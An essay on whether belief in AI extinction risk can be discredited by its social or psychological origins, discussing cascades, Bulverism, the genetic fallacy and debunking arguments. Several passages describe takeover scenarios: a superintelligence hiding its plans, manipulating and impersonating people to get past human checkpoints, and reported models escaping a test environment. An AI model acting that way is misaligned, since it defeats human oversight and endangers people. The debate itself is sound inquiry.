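Anyone who suspects a contagion can find support in Coxon's biography. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), a profile in Hindustan Times, says that he came across Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school and spent his young adulthood among London's rationalists. It also says that he decided on his own to leave the industry and then sought advice from people in AI safety, whose network of researchers at nonprofits quickly amplified his posts. Some of those nonprofits' funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good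 as possible. Supporters of faster AI development concluded that the resignation was part of a coordinated plot to win regulation favouring the biggest companies.

The evidence for coordination concerns publicity, and it doesn't show that anyone planned the resignation or told Coxon what to believe. People ask their friends to pass on a warning whether it is true or false. But an organised network was partly responsible for the size of the response, so it wasn't simply the spontaneous verdict of the AI industry. Coxon's years among the rationalists and his early reading of Bostrom matter more, because they show that he had met the conclusion long before he worked on any advanced system. He didn't arrive at the two companies as a neutral observer, though what he saw there may have strengthened his belief.

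Will DePue, a former colleague, described Coxon as a "normal researcher" who understood the risks as most of his peers did. If so, he was not a fanatic by the standards of his workplace. A critic could answer that the belief has spread through the whole workplace. The critic would then have to explain why people who build these systems every day are more easily misled about them than outsiders.

### Explaining why the warning spread

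Nathan Hamiel gives a social explanation for belief in AI risk, although his phrase "AI psychosis factory" suggests a diagnosis. He argues that people who have watched many films about murderous robots come to think such an outcome likely, because they suspend their disbelief for the story and don't regain it afterward. In his account, believers then hear mostly from other believers, and the ones with an audience grow more extreme to keep it. He asks why else anyone would call a book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The obvious alternative is that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote it, think the title is true. They may also have chosen it to sell copies, and we can't tell from the title alone which motive counted for more.

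Hamiel ridicules Coxon's claim, gives a short reason for rejecting it, and explains why people believe it before answering it at length. His main answer expands on his complaint that believers rarely explain how extinction would happen. He responds to the famous example of an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them, arguing that people would notice a runaway factory long before that happened. He also objects to the idea that AI will manipulate everyone, on the grounds that people easily manipulate AI systems too.

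These are proper replies to particular stories. A believer would say that a system able to outplan its makers would also foresee that they might notice, and would hide what it was doing. Hamiel calls this kind of answer magic, and he is right that it can let a believer avoid ever giving details. Hubinger disputes Hamiel's other objection, that recursive self-improvement lacks evidence, and says it is happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Outsiders can't easily check his claim, but the dispute is about facts, and a theory of bubbles and audiences won't resolve it.

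Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn’t*, gives a more careful account of how such a belief could spread. He asks why Coxon's warning reached far more people than earlier warnings with nearly the same message. Jan Leike posted one when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and 6.1 million people saw it. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he warned that the world was in peril, and about 1 million people saw his warning.

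Lichtenberg's explanation uses the "availability cascade", an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily it comes to mind. When somebody voices a fear, it comes to mind a little more easily for those who hear it, and so seems a little more plausible to them. Some of them then repeat it, which makes it more plausible to others. The process can continue without any new evidence about the danger.

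A related process, the information cascade, can take hold even when everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose two people read a warning about AI, judge it sound and share it. A third privately doubts it but thinks that two judgements probably outweigh one, and shares it too. The fourth reader sees three endorsements and can't tell that only two reflect the sharer's own opinion. Each later reader sees more endorsements and so has more reason to follow them, though they still rest on only two independent judgements. A cascade can start almost by accident, depending on the hour of a post or which accounts share it first.

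Lichtenberg stresses that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. He concludes that Coxon's enormous reach doesn't by itself make his claim more credible than Sharma's. For the same reason, the cascade doesn't make the claim less credible. Lichtenberg doesn't address the claim itself, and doesn't need to, because he is explaining why it drew attention.

He adds that the public was more willing to listen in 2026. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, and by September 64 percent of people in one poll said building them rapidly was not a good thing. But 77 percent were worried about their electricity rates, so much of this hostility had nothing to do with extinction. People who felt it might welcome a former insider's attack on AI companies without accepting his forecast. The 100 million figure is the number of people who saw the posts, and some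 of them surely thought Coxon was wrong.

The cascade also does a poor job of explaining why the insiders believe. Hubinger did not come to his view on 9 September because a post was popular. If Coxon is right that senior researchers express fear in private and tone it down in public, some of them may have used the occasion to admit a belief they already held. An outsider could easily mistake those admissions for conversions. Social pressure would still have had an effect, but until that week it would have made the belief look rarer than it was.

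Philip Ball gives a longer history in Prospect, tracing the fear of artificial beings from *Frankenstein* through Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers wipe out humanity, to the *Terminator* films. He thinks the AI industry has exploited these stories, along with the myth that a few brilliant men build machines that no one else can understand, so that journalists are awed by its predictions when they should question them. His account could explain why a television presenter was stunned when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told her that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". It explains less well who holds the belief, since sceptics grew up with the same stories and Ball knows them better than most.

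Ball says that the real counter-argument concerns how the debate is framed, not the probabilities. He explains the fear first and then questions the ideas behind it. He argues that artificial general intelligence is an arbitrary collection of abilities that companies can measure and sell, with empathy left out, and that few scientists who study the mind share Hinton's suspicion that current AI is aware. Both points may be right without making the danger smaller, because believers are afraid of roughly that kind of machine, one that plans well and feels nothing for anyone.

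He also objects that talk of extinction distracts governments from harms AI is already causing, such as spreading disinformation and displacing workers. Whether it is a distraction depends on the probability of extinction, which he sets aside. A one in ten chance of everyone dying within a decade would deserve a government's attention even if its other work suffered somewhat, but a one in a million chance might not.

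### Breakdowns and violence around the rationalists

The best evidence for calling the movement a cult comes from events in and near the rationalist community of the San Francisco Bay Area. Andreessen's essay links to one account of them. Jessica Taylor is a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, which researches the dangers of AI. In October 2021 she published a long post on LessWrong about her time there. She described secrecy about research, the strain of believing that very little time was left, and her own psychotic episode in 2017, which put her in hospital. In March 2023 Bloomberg Businessweek reported on her experience, together with several women's allegations of sexual harassment and abuse in the wider community.

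Her post is first-hand evidence of isolation and pressure inside the institute. It describes people who could not freely discuss their work with outsiders while believing that the fate of the world might depend on it. Other members of the community disputed her view of what caused her breakdown and other people's, and pointed to particular individuals and to drugs. Nobody has established how much the belief in AI catastrophe contributed to the breakdowns. The women's accusations, where true, show grave failings by the men involved and by anyone who protected them, but they have little to do with how people formed their views about AI.

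The most violent case involves the Zizians, a small group that formed around a blogger known as Ziz on the edge of the same community. In early 2025 the Associated Press reported that the authorities had linked the group to six deaths in three states. The dead included a California landlord who had been due to testify about an earlier attack on him. He was stabbed on 17 January 2025, and a Border Patrol agent was shot in Vermont three days later. Prosecutors brought charges over both killings.

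The group looks like a cult in the ordinary sense of the word, and some of its members had come to it through an interest in AI risk. It had also broken with the organisations that most rationalists belong to. In November 2019 the police arrested four of its members at a protest against the Center for Applied Rationality, which was holding a retreat. The killings show that a closed and dangerous group can form among people who take AI risk very seriously, and they suggest that the larger community was slow to protect vulnerable members. They don't show that the larger community is itself such a group, because the people in this one had split from it.

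In both cases, the people lived or worked closely with other believers. A critic can fairly say that anyone whose friends, housemates and employer all share one alarming belief will find it hard to judge that belief well, and such a believer has good reason to seek out people who disagree. The charge against AI risk belief as a whole needs more support, because many who hold the belief have never been in that position.

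### How far the belief extends

*Why AI may not save the world*, an investor's reply to Andreessen, objects that people with opposite views about life and ethics agree that AI could threaten humanity. It names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who created the methods behind current AI. Both had signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Bill Gates and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed it.

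The cult explanation is hard to apply to Hinton. He made his career in universities and at Google, well away from the rationalists, and for most of it believed that general AI was decades off. He then revised that estimate, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. He changed his mind late in life about a technology he helped invent, which does not obviously suggest that he gave in to a social circle. He could still be wrong, and Ball's doubts about his views on machine awareness are a reason to examine his other judgements carefully.

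Surveys include researchers who have never signed a public statement about AI risk. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Only about 15 percent of the researchers contacted replied, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply.

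Hamiel criticises combining extinction and disempowerment, since losing power is very different from being dead, and he would give disempowerment a probability above zero. This is a fair complaint about any headline that mentions only extinction. It is a weaker objection to AI risk belief, which includes catastrophes comparable to extinction, though people can disagree about whether a living but powerless humanity belongs in that category. The researchers answered the survey almost three years before Coxon resigned, so the cascade of September 2026 can't have produced their answers.

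The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* shows how common concern has become inside the companies. According to Lichtenberg, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including co-founders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI. They asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, after reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment. Many signatories may hold AI risk belief, but supporting the request doesn't require it. Someone who expects AI to cause nothing worse than a wave of computer crime could also sign it.

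The belief is shared by thousands of researchers in different countries, at rival employers and in universities, so a closed group can hardly explain it. Believers also disagree in public about what to do. Coxon thinks nobody should be running the AI race in its present form, while Hubinger stays at Anthropic and says the company is trying its best. When Coxon left, colleagues who stayed endorsed his warning, and his chief executive was polite about it. Cults are usually harsher to members who leave and denounce them. A critic might reply that Coxon left a company but still held the belief, and that a better comparison would be someone who left after deciding AI was safe.

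The breadth of this agreement doesn't prove that the believers reached their conclusion independently. Coxon read Bostrom, and Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, so two of the best-known witnesses of September 2026 drew on the same small body of writing. Many of the surveyed researchers will have met the argument there too, or heard it from someone who had. Companies that talk about the danger attract applicants who already believe in it. Employees who sign an open letter can see which of their colleagues have signed, and a famous scientist's signature encourages others to sign. To the extent that these links explain the agreement, each extra name adds less evidence than the one before.

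This kind of dependence is ordinary, however. Most biologists learned about natural selection from a teacher, and few have repeated Darwin's observations. The value of each person's agreement depends on what they did after hearing the argument. A researcher who examined it and found no mistake has independently checked the reasoning, even if the idea was Bostrom's, while one who agreed because respected colleagues did has not. A list of signatures doesn't show which signatories checked the argument, and calling the movement a cult doesn't either. Interviewers could start to find out by asking signatories which step of the argument they find weakest and what would change their minds.

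## The view that a belief's origin has no bearing on its truth

Many believers would say that their childhoods, friendships and workplaces are irrelevant to whether AI could kill everyone. Answering that question requires studying AI, and a complete account of why each believer holds the belief would not settle it. Even if every one of them had picked up the idea from a frightened friend, companies would still be trying to build systems that outdo people at planning and persuasion, and the belief's origin would not affect whether the companies' engineers know how to give those systems safe goals.

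The history of smoking bans supports this reply. A smoker might try to discredit modern bans by mentioning that the Nazi government campaigned against tobacco. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, answers that we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful, and would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

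A remarkable origin isn't evidence for a belief either. The chemist August Kekulé claimed to have discovered the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* points out that the dream was no evidence for or against the structure, and chemists had to test it. Similarly, if Jacob Coxon gave up valuable shares to warn the public, that suggests he is sincere, but it doesn't make his forecast correct.

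The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel gave this mistake its usual name, the genetic fallacy. A handbook chapter, *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), defines it as arguing for a conclusion solely from the origin of a claim. The word "solely" leaves room to consider a belief's origin alongside other evidence.

### Lewis's rule

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar who wrote the Narnia books, gave the reply its most famous form. He published a short version in a magazine in March 1941 and read a longer one to the Socratic Club, an Oxford debating society, in 1944. In *Bulverism*, Lewis (1941) imagines that he has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. Somebody suspects him of wishful thinking. Lewis says that this person can find out whether he is right only by working through the sum, not by examining his psychological condition. His wishes matter only if the sum turns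 out to be wrong, when they may explain how he made the mistake.

Lewis then invents Ezekiel Bulver, who at five hears his parents arguing. His father maintains that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Ezekiel concludes that he never needs to refute anybody, since he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain the error. The father's claim is true of every triangle, because a straight line is the shortest route between two corners, so he would be right even if he insisted on it out of male pride.

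Lewis's rule is that you must show that someone is wrong before you explain why he made the mistake. The order matters because there may be no mistake to explain. But the rule shouldn't stop anyone from asking why a belief spreads, as Lichtenberg asked about Coxon's warning.

Bulverism differs slightly from the genetic fallacy. Someone who commits the genetic fallacy treats a belief's origin as proof that it is false, while a Bulverist assumes the belief is false and cites its origin only to explain the error. The philosopher Antony Flew's term "subject/motive shift" covers both, since in each case the speaker moves from discussing whether a claim is true to discussing why someone makes it.

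In practice the labels overlap. A logic textbook exercise in Dowden's *Genetic Fallacy* has a senator ask who is responsible for a crisis and a president answer that the senator's charges are politically motivated. Dowden accepts that the president's mistake can be called an attack on the senator's character, an avoidance of the issue or a genetic fallacy. The people who answered Coxon's warning by alleging a plot to win favourable regulation responded in much the same way. Their allegation did not address whether AI is dangerous.

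### The inference written out

Critics rarely set out the reasoning that would take them from a believer's anxiety to the safety of AI. Written in full, it would look like this:

1. A woman believes that AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction.
2. Anxiety produced her belief.
3. Any belief that anxiety produces is false. **(This premise fails.)**
4. Therefore AI does not have a substantial chance of causing human extinction.

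The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, and it doesn't follow without the third. But that premise would "refute" an anxious man's belief that he had left the gas on, even if he really had.

The third premise also leads to a contradiction. Suppose anxiety convinces a tenant that her boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, while anxiety about the cost of repairs convinces her landlord that it isn't. The premise implies that both beliefs are false because anxiety produced them. But the boiler is either leaking or not, so one of the beliefs must be true.

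A critic could use the weaker premise that beliefs produced by anxiety are usually false. This might be right for some kinds of belief, but the critic would need evidence of how often anxious people are wrong about dangers of this sort. Or the critic could say only that anxiety gives the woman no good grounds for her belief, which philosophers call a debunking argument. This is a much better argument, but it leaves open whether AI is dangerous and whether someone else has good grounds for thinking so.

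### The charge against the trauma account

Readers of Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* used Lewis's word against it. One complained that "the whole 'trauma' thing is too much like Bulverism for my taste." Yet this reader also expected 2028 to look mostly like 2025. The scenario *AI 2027* depends partly on systems that reason in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that people can't read, instead of in words. The reader thought this would require fundamental changes to model design, which could easily take three years to reach production. They shared much of Valentine's doubt about the dates, but based it on the technology.

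Valentine replied that he wasn't declaring his critics wrong in advance, because he hoped events would test his account.

Another reader then tested the charge by writing it as a schema in which a group makes an argument, someone assumes the group must be wrong because of some characteristic of its members, and that person concludes that the argument is flawed. The reader used the case for an AI takeover by 2030 as the argument, and the pain that Valentine thought many clever people had carried since infancy as the characteristic. The reader added that people outside LessWrong also predict a catastrophe, and asked how their argument could become wrong because a traumatised group had started making it too. Anyone who uses the trauma account to show that AI is safe cannot answer this question.

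Valentine does not use it that way, so the schema's conclusion isn't his. The reader noticed that his post seemed to make a further claim, that the group's pain prevents it from evaluating the argument. That is closer to what he believes, and Lewis's rule doesn't defeat it, because evidence about a person is relevant to whether pain impairs their judgement. But Valentine doesn't have enough of that evidence.

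### An objection that a reader can assess

A critic who accepts Lewis's rule can still make many arguments against the belief in AI risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects three objections from newspapers, interviews and blogs and rewrites each as numbered premises with a conclusion. The first is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The second is that guarding against ordinary human failings, such as recklessness and malice, would be enough protection. The third is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI before it could destroy them.

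Swoboda and his co-authors consider it "of little or no relevance" who has put an objection forward, and the same standard should apply to them. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. The paper finds fault with all three objections, as a suspicious reader might expect from that affiliation. But it states its premises, so the reader can check whether the faults are real.

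The objection about chances to stop AI, which the paper calls the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, bears most directly on AI risk belief. Its first premise is that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. The second premise is that people can intervene at any checkpoint they reach, and the conclusion is that they can prevent the catastrophe.

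Each part has a source in public debate. Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would depend on them for electricity and computer chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice a computer trying to exterminate them and then turn it off.

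Swoboda and colleagues answer by dividing the checkpoints into those before a superintelligence exists and those after. They agree that people can act beforehand, and note that the call for a pause was an attempt to do so. They doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence is by definition far better than people in virtually every field, including planning and persuasion. It could earn money on the financial markets, shape public opinion through social media and impersonate people. By the time somebody noticed the danger, people might be able to intervene only in theory.

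A defender of the argument could reply that being cleverer than everyone doesn't give a machine control of a chip factory, because the people who run it might refuse to cooperate. A believer would answer that employees already follow instructions emailed from head office and seldom check who wrote them. They now disagree about how far money and persuasion can substitute for physical control. People can investigate that by studying fraud, factories and the behaviour of existing AI systems, without considering anyone's temperament.

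The argument's conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because the chance of extinction can be substantial even if people have several opportunities to avoid it. They may fail to use them because they don't recognise a checkpoint when they reach it or because each company fears that a rival will carry on. Many believers also give Pinker's advice not to build the machine.

Schmidt later changed his mind, and by 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, mainly through malicious use. But that doesn't answer the question he asked in 2016, just as Hinton's late change of mind doesn't prove that Hinton is right.

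The paper's treatment of the distraction objection shows how to make a charge about motives easier to assess. Some critics say that technology companies encourage talk of extinction to escape rules about the harm they do now. Executives' intentions are hard to prove, so the paper restates the objection mostly as a list of effects the talk should have if the critics are right, such as more hype and investment. For each effect, Swoboda and his colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harm. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success both attracted the money and alarmed people. Even if the objection succeeded, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction, but the risk could still be just as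 large.

### Psychological explanations of doubt

Believers in AI risk also explain their opponents' views psychologically. They may attribute doubt to denial, refusing to take in a fact because it is unbearable, or to normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that life will go on much as before. They may also say that people who have spent their careers building AI, and are paid for it, don't want to learn that it is dangerous. Coxon's remark that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes is an explanation of this general kind.

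In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a blog post from August 2023, Yoshua Bengio gives a first-hand account of how he resisted the belief he now holds. Bengio, who had worked on AI since 1986, read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. He says he understood the argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant for him and his career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

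When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He attributes the earlier resistance to people's need to see themselves as good. A researcher who accepts the danger has to consider that his life's work may have contributed to it, and will be tempted to dismiss the thought or take comfort in reassuring arguments. In an interview for TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio compared the discovery to being told, after a lifetime of acting well, that you had been building a bomb.

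This is credible, and it probably describes other researchers too. But Bengio also had reasons for his earlier view. The systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening, and human-level AI looked very far off. A colleague who gives those reasons today may be avoiding the evidence, as Bengio was, or may have examined the newer systems and found them less impressive than he did. Telling the colleague about motivated reasoning won't show that the systems are dangerous. Concluding that a doubt is mistaken because career pride produced it requires a premise like the one about anxiety, and that premise fails for the same reason.

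Bengio's later history is a clearer example. In January, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year. His nonprofit, LawZero, was working on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would make honest predictions about the world and have no goals of its own. He was now very confident that developers could build AI without hidden aims, though he admitted that few others who worry about catastrophe agreed.

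Someone determined to explain Bengio psychologically could therefore do so for three of his views. He doubted the danger while his self-respect depended on AI research. He came to believe in it when, as he told Goldman, the matter "exploded in my face thinking about my children". He grew hopeful once he was leading an organisation with a solution to offer. All three explanations may be partly true, but we can't tell from them whether Scientist AI would work. A critic who treated each as a refutation would have to reject his doubt, his alarm and his hope.

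In the same interview, Bengio applied the term "motivated cognition" to the leading AI companies. He said that many of their leaders share his concerns, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. Competition then pushes them towards seeing their own work as inherently beneficial. He was questioning their view of their own role rather than their view of the danger. His explanation is plausible, but it does not refute the companies' argument that if someone less careful would build the same systems anyway, a careful company at the frontier might reduce the risk. To refute that, Bengio would have to show that a careful company adds more risk by speeding up the race than its caution removes.

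Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin, thought that insiders warn of extinction because it impresses investors, while others think that insiders deny the danger because their pay depends on it. If a salary can explain a warning and a reassurance equally well, knowing that someone earns one doesn't help us decide which to believe. Explaining beliefs by people's careers has a similar problem. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the same technology. All three had their life's work at stake, but only LeCun concluded that today's systems pose no catastrophic risk.

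A believer can always rescue the explanation by adjusting it. In *Thinking about Thinking*, Flew (1975) imagines a Scottish newspaper reader who learns of a crime in England and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. A week later he reads about a worse crime by a man from Aberdeen. He ought to give up his claim, but he may say instead that no *true* Scot would do it. Someone who claims that everybody who understands AI fears it has the same choice about LeCun, who doesn't fear it. They can give up the claim, or they can say that LeCun doesn't truly understand AI or is in denial. Critics do this too when they decide that a calm believer must be hiding his panic.

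Lewis foresaw that both sides of a dispute would dismiss each other's beliefs by pointing to their causes. A reader of A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* quotes the longer version of his essay, where he says that all beliefs have causes and that a reason is a special kind of cause. The Bulverist tries to show that his opponent has only causes while he himself has reasons. Someone who believes in AI risk because of Bostrom's argument may also have been a lonely teenager when he read it, and someone who rejects the risk because of Vermeer's research on nuclear weapons and pathogens may also find that conclusion comforting. Bengio thinks biases probably still affect his own thinking. He asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty, and he objects equally to confident predictions of doom and to ridicule of the danger as science fiction.

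### Arguments and the people who vouch for them

Lewis's example depends on a sum that anyone can check. Suppose instead that his account books are locked in an office and he tells a friend his balance. The friend knows that Lewis has overestimated it every month this year, so he would sensibly discount the figure, although Lewis could be right this time. Lewis's claim that you can never come to any conclusion by examining someone's psychological condition is too strong for a case like this, where the friend has no other evidence.

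Most people are in the friend's position when they hear about AI risk. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton and LeCun assess it so differently that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. A listener who can't follow the research has good reason to ask how each man's earlier forecasts turned out and whether anything is distorting his judgement.

Logic textbooks often list an appeal to someone's motive or bias as a fallacy, the circumstantial *ad hominem*. Hitchcock rejects that classification in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, and courtroom practice suggests why. A lawyer who asks whether a witness owes the defendant money has made no mistake in reasoning, because the jury has to decide how far to rely on the witness's word. Likewise, if believers in AI risk ask the public to take the danger seriously because eminent scientists do, they can't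 invoke Lewis when somebody asks how reliable those scientists are.

Bengio's post contains both an argument and testimony. He repeats Hinton's argument that machines with human-level intelligence would soon surpass people, because computers can share what they learn many orders of magnitude faster than people, who exchange about 39 bits of information a second by talking. Anyone can examine that argument without knowing anything about Bengio. But he doesn't show a calculation behind his 90 percent confidence that human-level AI will arrive in 5 to 20 years, so a reader who adopts the figure is relying on his judgement. His admission that he looked the other way for years helps a reader assess that judgement, because it shows that he has misjudged AI before and that he changed his mind when the systems improved.

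## When a belief's origin does count against it

A driver believes her tank is full because the fuel gauge reads full. A friend then finds a break in the wire between the tank and the gauge, so the needle moves freely. She has lost her reason to think the tank is full, but she has no reason to think it is empty. McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, uses this example to explain an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop trusting the source of a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, such as the engine cutting out on the way home.

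McBrayer varies the example. If the friend finds that the gauge works properly, the driver has better support for her belief. If he finds that the factory fitted the float backwards, so the gauge reads full when the tank is empty, she has lost her reason for the belief and gained a reason to reject it.

Critics who trace AI risk belief to distress are usually describing people who would be alarmed whatever the facts were. If so, we learn nothing about AI from their alarm. To conclude from that alarm that AI is safe, a critic would need evidence that distressed people predict catastrophe more often when there is no danger than when there is.

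Learning where a belief came from can also be harmless. *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* describes someone who remembers eating a durian, a spiky tropical fruit, for breakfast. If a trusted friend says she watched him eat it, he has learned what caused his memory and can go on believing it. If she says she watched him take a drug that reliably produces vivid memories of eating unusual fruit, he should stop believing it, because this explanation of his memory doesn't involve his having eaten a durian.

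McBrayer denies that there is a genetic fallacy, if the term means that a belief's origin is never relevant to its truth. Someone who draws a marble unseen from an urn in which 90 percent of the marbles are white has good reason to think it is white. Similarly, a belief from a source that is right 90 percent of the time is probably true. But a prediction that the world will end on 31 December is doubtful if it came from a charlatan who has wrongly predicted the end of the world every year.

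### Causes, reasons and beliefs about the future

In *You just believe that because…* (2010), Roger White doubts that facts about a belief's causes can do much on their own to discredit it. One difficulty is that "Why do you believe that?" can be a request for a cause or for a reason. If Jacob Coxon answered "Because I read Bostrom", he could be describing how he came to the belief in his schooldays or referring to Bostrom's argument. A critic who hears only the first meaning will think he has found an embarrassing origin when Coxon has given him a reason.

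Another difficulty is that learning where a belief came from may give no new reason to doubt it. Suppose a philosopher realises that he would have rejected one of his views if he had studied at a different university. On White's account, this should trouble him mainly because capable people at the other university disagree with him, and he could have known that without looking into his own past. Similarly, someone may realise that he would never have feared AI if he hadn't met the London rationalists, but he learns little from this that he couldn't have learned from Yann LeCun's disagreement.

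Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds a common structure in disputes about morality, mathematics, colour and religion. The debunker claims that the facts in question play no part in explaining why people hold a belief, and that anyone who realises this loses their justification for it. In Korman's simplest example, a reader believes a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that the author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any such planet. The reader should stop believing the book, even though the events might by chance have happened.

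AI risk belief is harder to fit into this structure because it is about the future. A catastrophe in 2035 can't have caused anyone's belief in 2026. If a belief were justified only when the fact it describes had caused it, no forecast would be justified, including the forecast that AI will turn out well. White raised this objection, and Korman considers a weaker requirement that avoids it, under which a belief about the future can be justified if some further fact explains both the belief and the event. For example, the laws of nature explain why the sun will rise tomorrow, and they also explain the past sunrises that lead people to expect it.

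For AI, the further facts would be about the present: what current systems can do, how well engineers can control them and what companies plan to build next. If a researcher's alarm is a response to those facts, and they are the facts that would bring about a catastrophe, her belief has the right kind of connection to the danger. Her belief lacks that connection if she would be just as alarmed whatever the systems could do.

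Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, prefer a test based on probability. In one of their examples, Carlos concludes that Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class, then learns that Alice gives everybody an A. Bob would have gotten the A whether or not he was a good student, so the grade is not evidence that he is. More generally, they argue that someone loses a justification for a belief on learning that the justification is at least as likely to be true if the belief is false as if it is true.

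This test applies to each justification separately, so a belief can have a ridiculous cause and still be justified. Bourget and Mendelovici imagine that a random cosmic event gives a child the belief that ripe Gala apples are red, and fixes it so firmly that no later experience can strengthen or weaken it. She grows up and sees many red Gala apples. These play no part in causing her belief, but they are excellent evidence for it. She therefore needn't give it up when she learns about the cosmic event.

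In *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, Egeland (2022) argues that debunking arguments generally have a simple, valid form and that they rely on no special principle. Whether a particular argument succeeds depends on whether its account of what caused the belief supports its premises.

### The argument against a particular believer

A debunking argument against someone who holds AI risk belief could run as follows:

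1. Distress produced her belief.
2. Distress would have produced it whether or not AI is dangerous.
3. She has no independent support for it.
4. Therefore she is not justified in holding it.

To show that distress produced her belief, a critic needs evidence that the distress came first and that the belief weakens when the distress lifts, and must also rule out other causes. McBrayer makes this point about the belief that God loves us, which might come from an overactive tendency to detect minds, from parents, from philosophical reflection or from religious experience. An unflattering account of one of these sources doesn't count against the belief until someone shows that the belief came from that source. A believer in AI risk might have acquired the belief through an anxious temperament, a trusted colleague, Bostrom's book or an afternoon using a new model. A survey showing that anxious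 people hold the belief more often would make the critic's explanation more likely in her case, but wouldn't establish it.

The claim that distress would have produced the belief regardless is harder to support than it looks, because anxiety may explain why someone is afraid without explaining why he is afraid of AI. Suppose a nervous man worried about nuclear war in 1983 and began to worry about AI in 2023, after trying ChatGPT. If chatbots had still been as weak as they were in 2015, he would have worried about something else, so his belief depended partly on what AI could do. A good reply is that an impressive chatbot would have frightened him whether or not it was dangerous, but to support this, a critic would have to compare how such people react to dangerous technologies with how they react to technologies that are merely impressive.

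Anyone making that comparison has to decide which cases to count. McBrayer describes the same problem with the tendency to detect minds, which is quite reliable if we count every time people sense another person nearby, but very unreliable if we count only the times they sense fairies, goblins and trolls. An anxious woman's worries about unlocked doors and unusual lumps may be right often enough to deserve attention. Predictions of human extinction have all been wrong so far, but nobody would be left to check a correct one. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which cases to count the generality problem, and some think it has no solution.

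A critic can show that someone's belief in AI risk lacks independent support only by looking at the reasons she gives. McBrayer criticises an argument that explains why belief in gods would be widespread whether or not gods exist. The explanation weakens the argument that gods must exist because so many people believe in them, but hardly any believers use that argument. Similarly, an account of how dread spreads among anxious people would not address the reasons of a person worried about AI if she had cited the results of safety tests on current models.

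How much a bad origin matters depends on how much else a person has to go on. McBrayer discusses Richard Joyce's example of a pill that makes anyone who takes it believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. A historian who has studied the wars and toured the battlefield can keep that belief even after discovering that someone slipped her the pill. A man who has never studied the subject should suspend his belief, though he can quickly restore it by looking up the answer on his phone. Someone who took up AI risk belief in a panic over a headline is in as weak a position as that man, but he can't settle the question by looking it up and would have to read the arguments on both sides.

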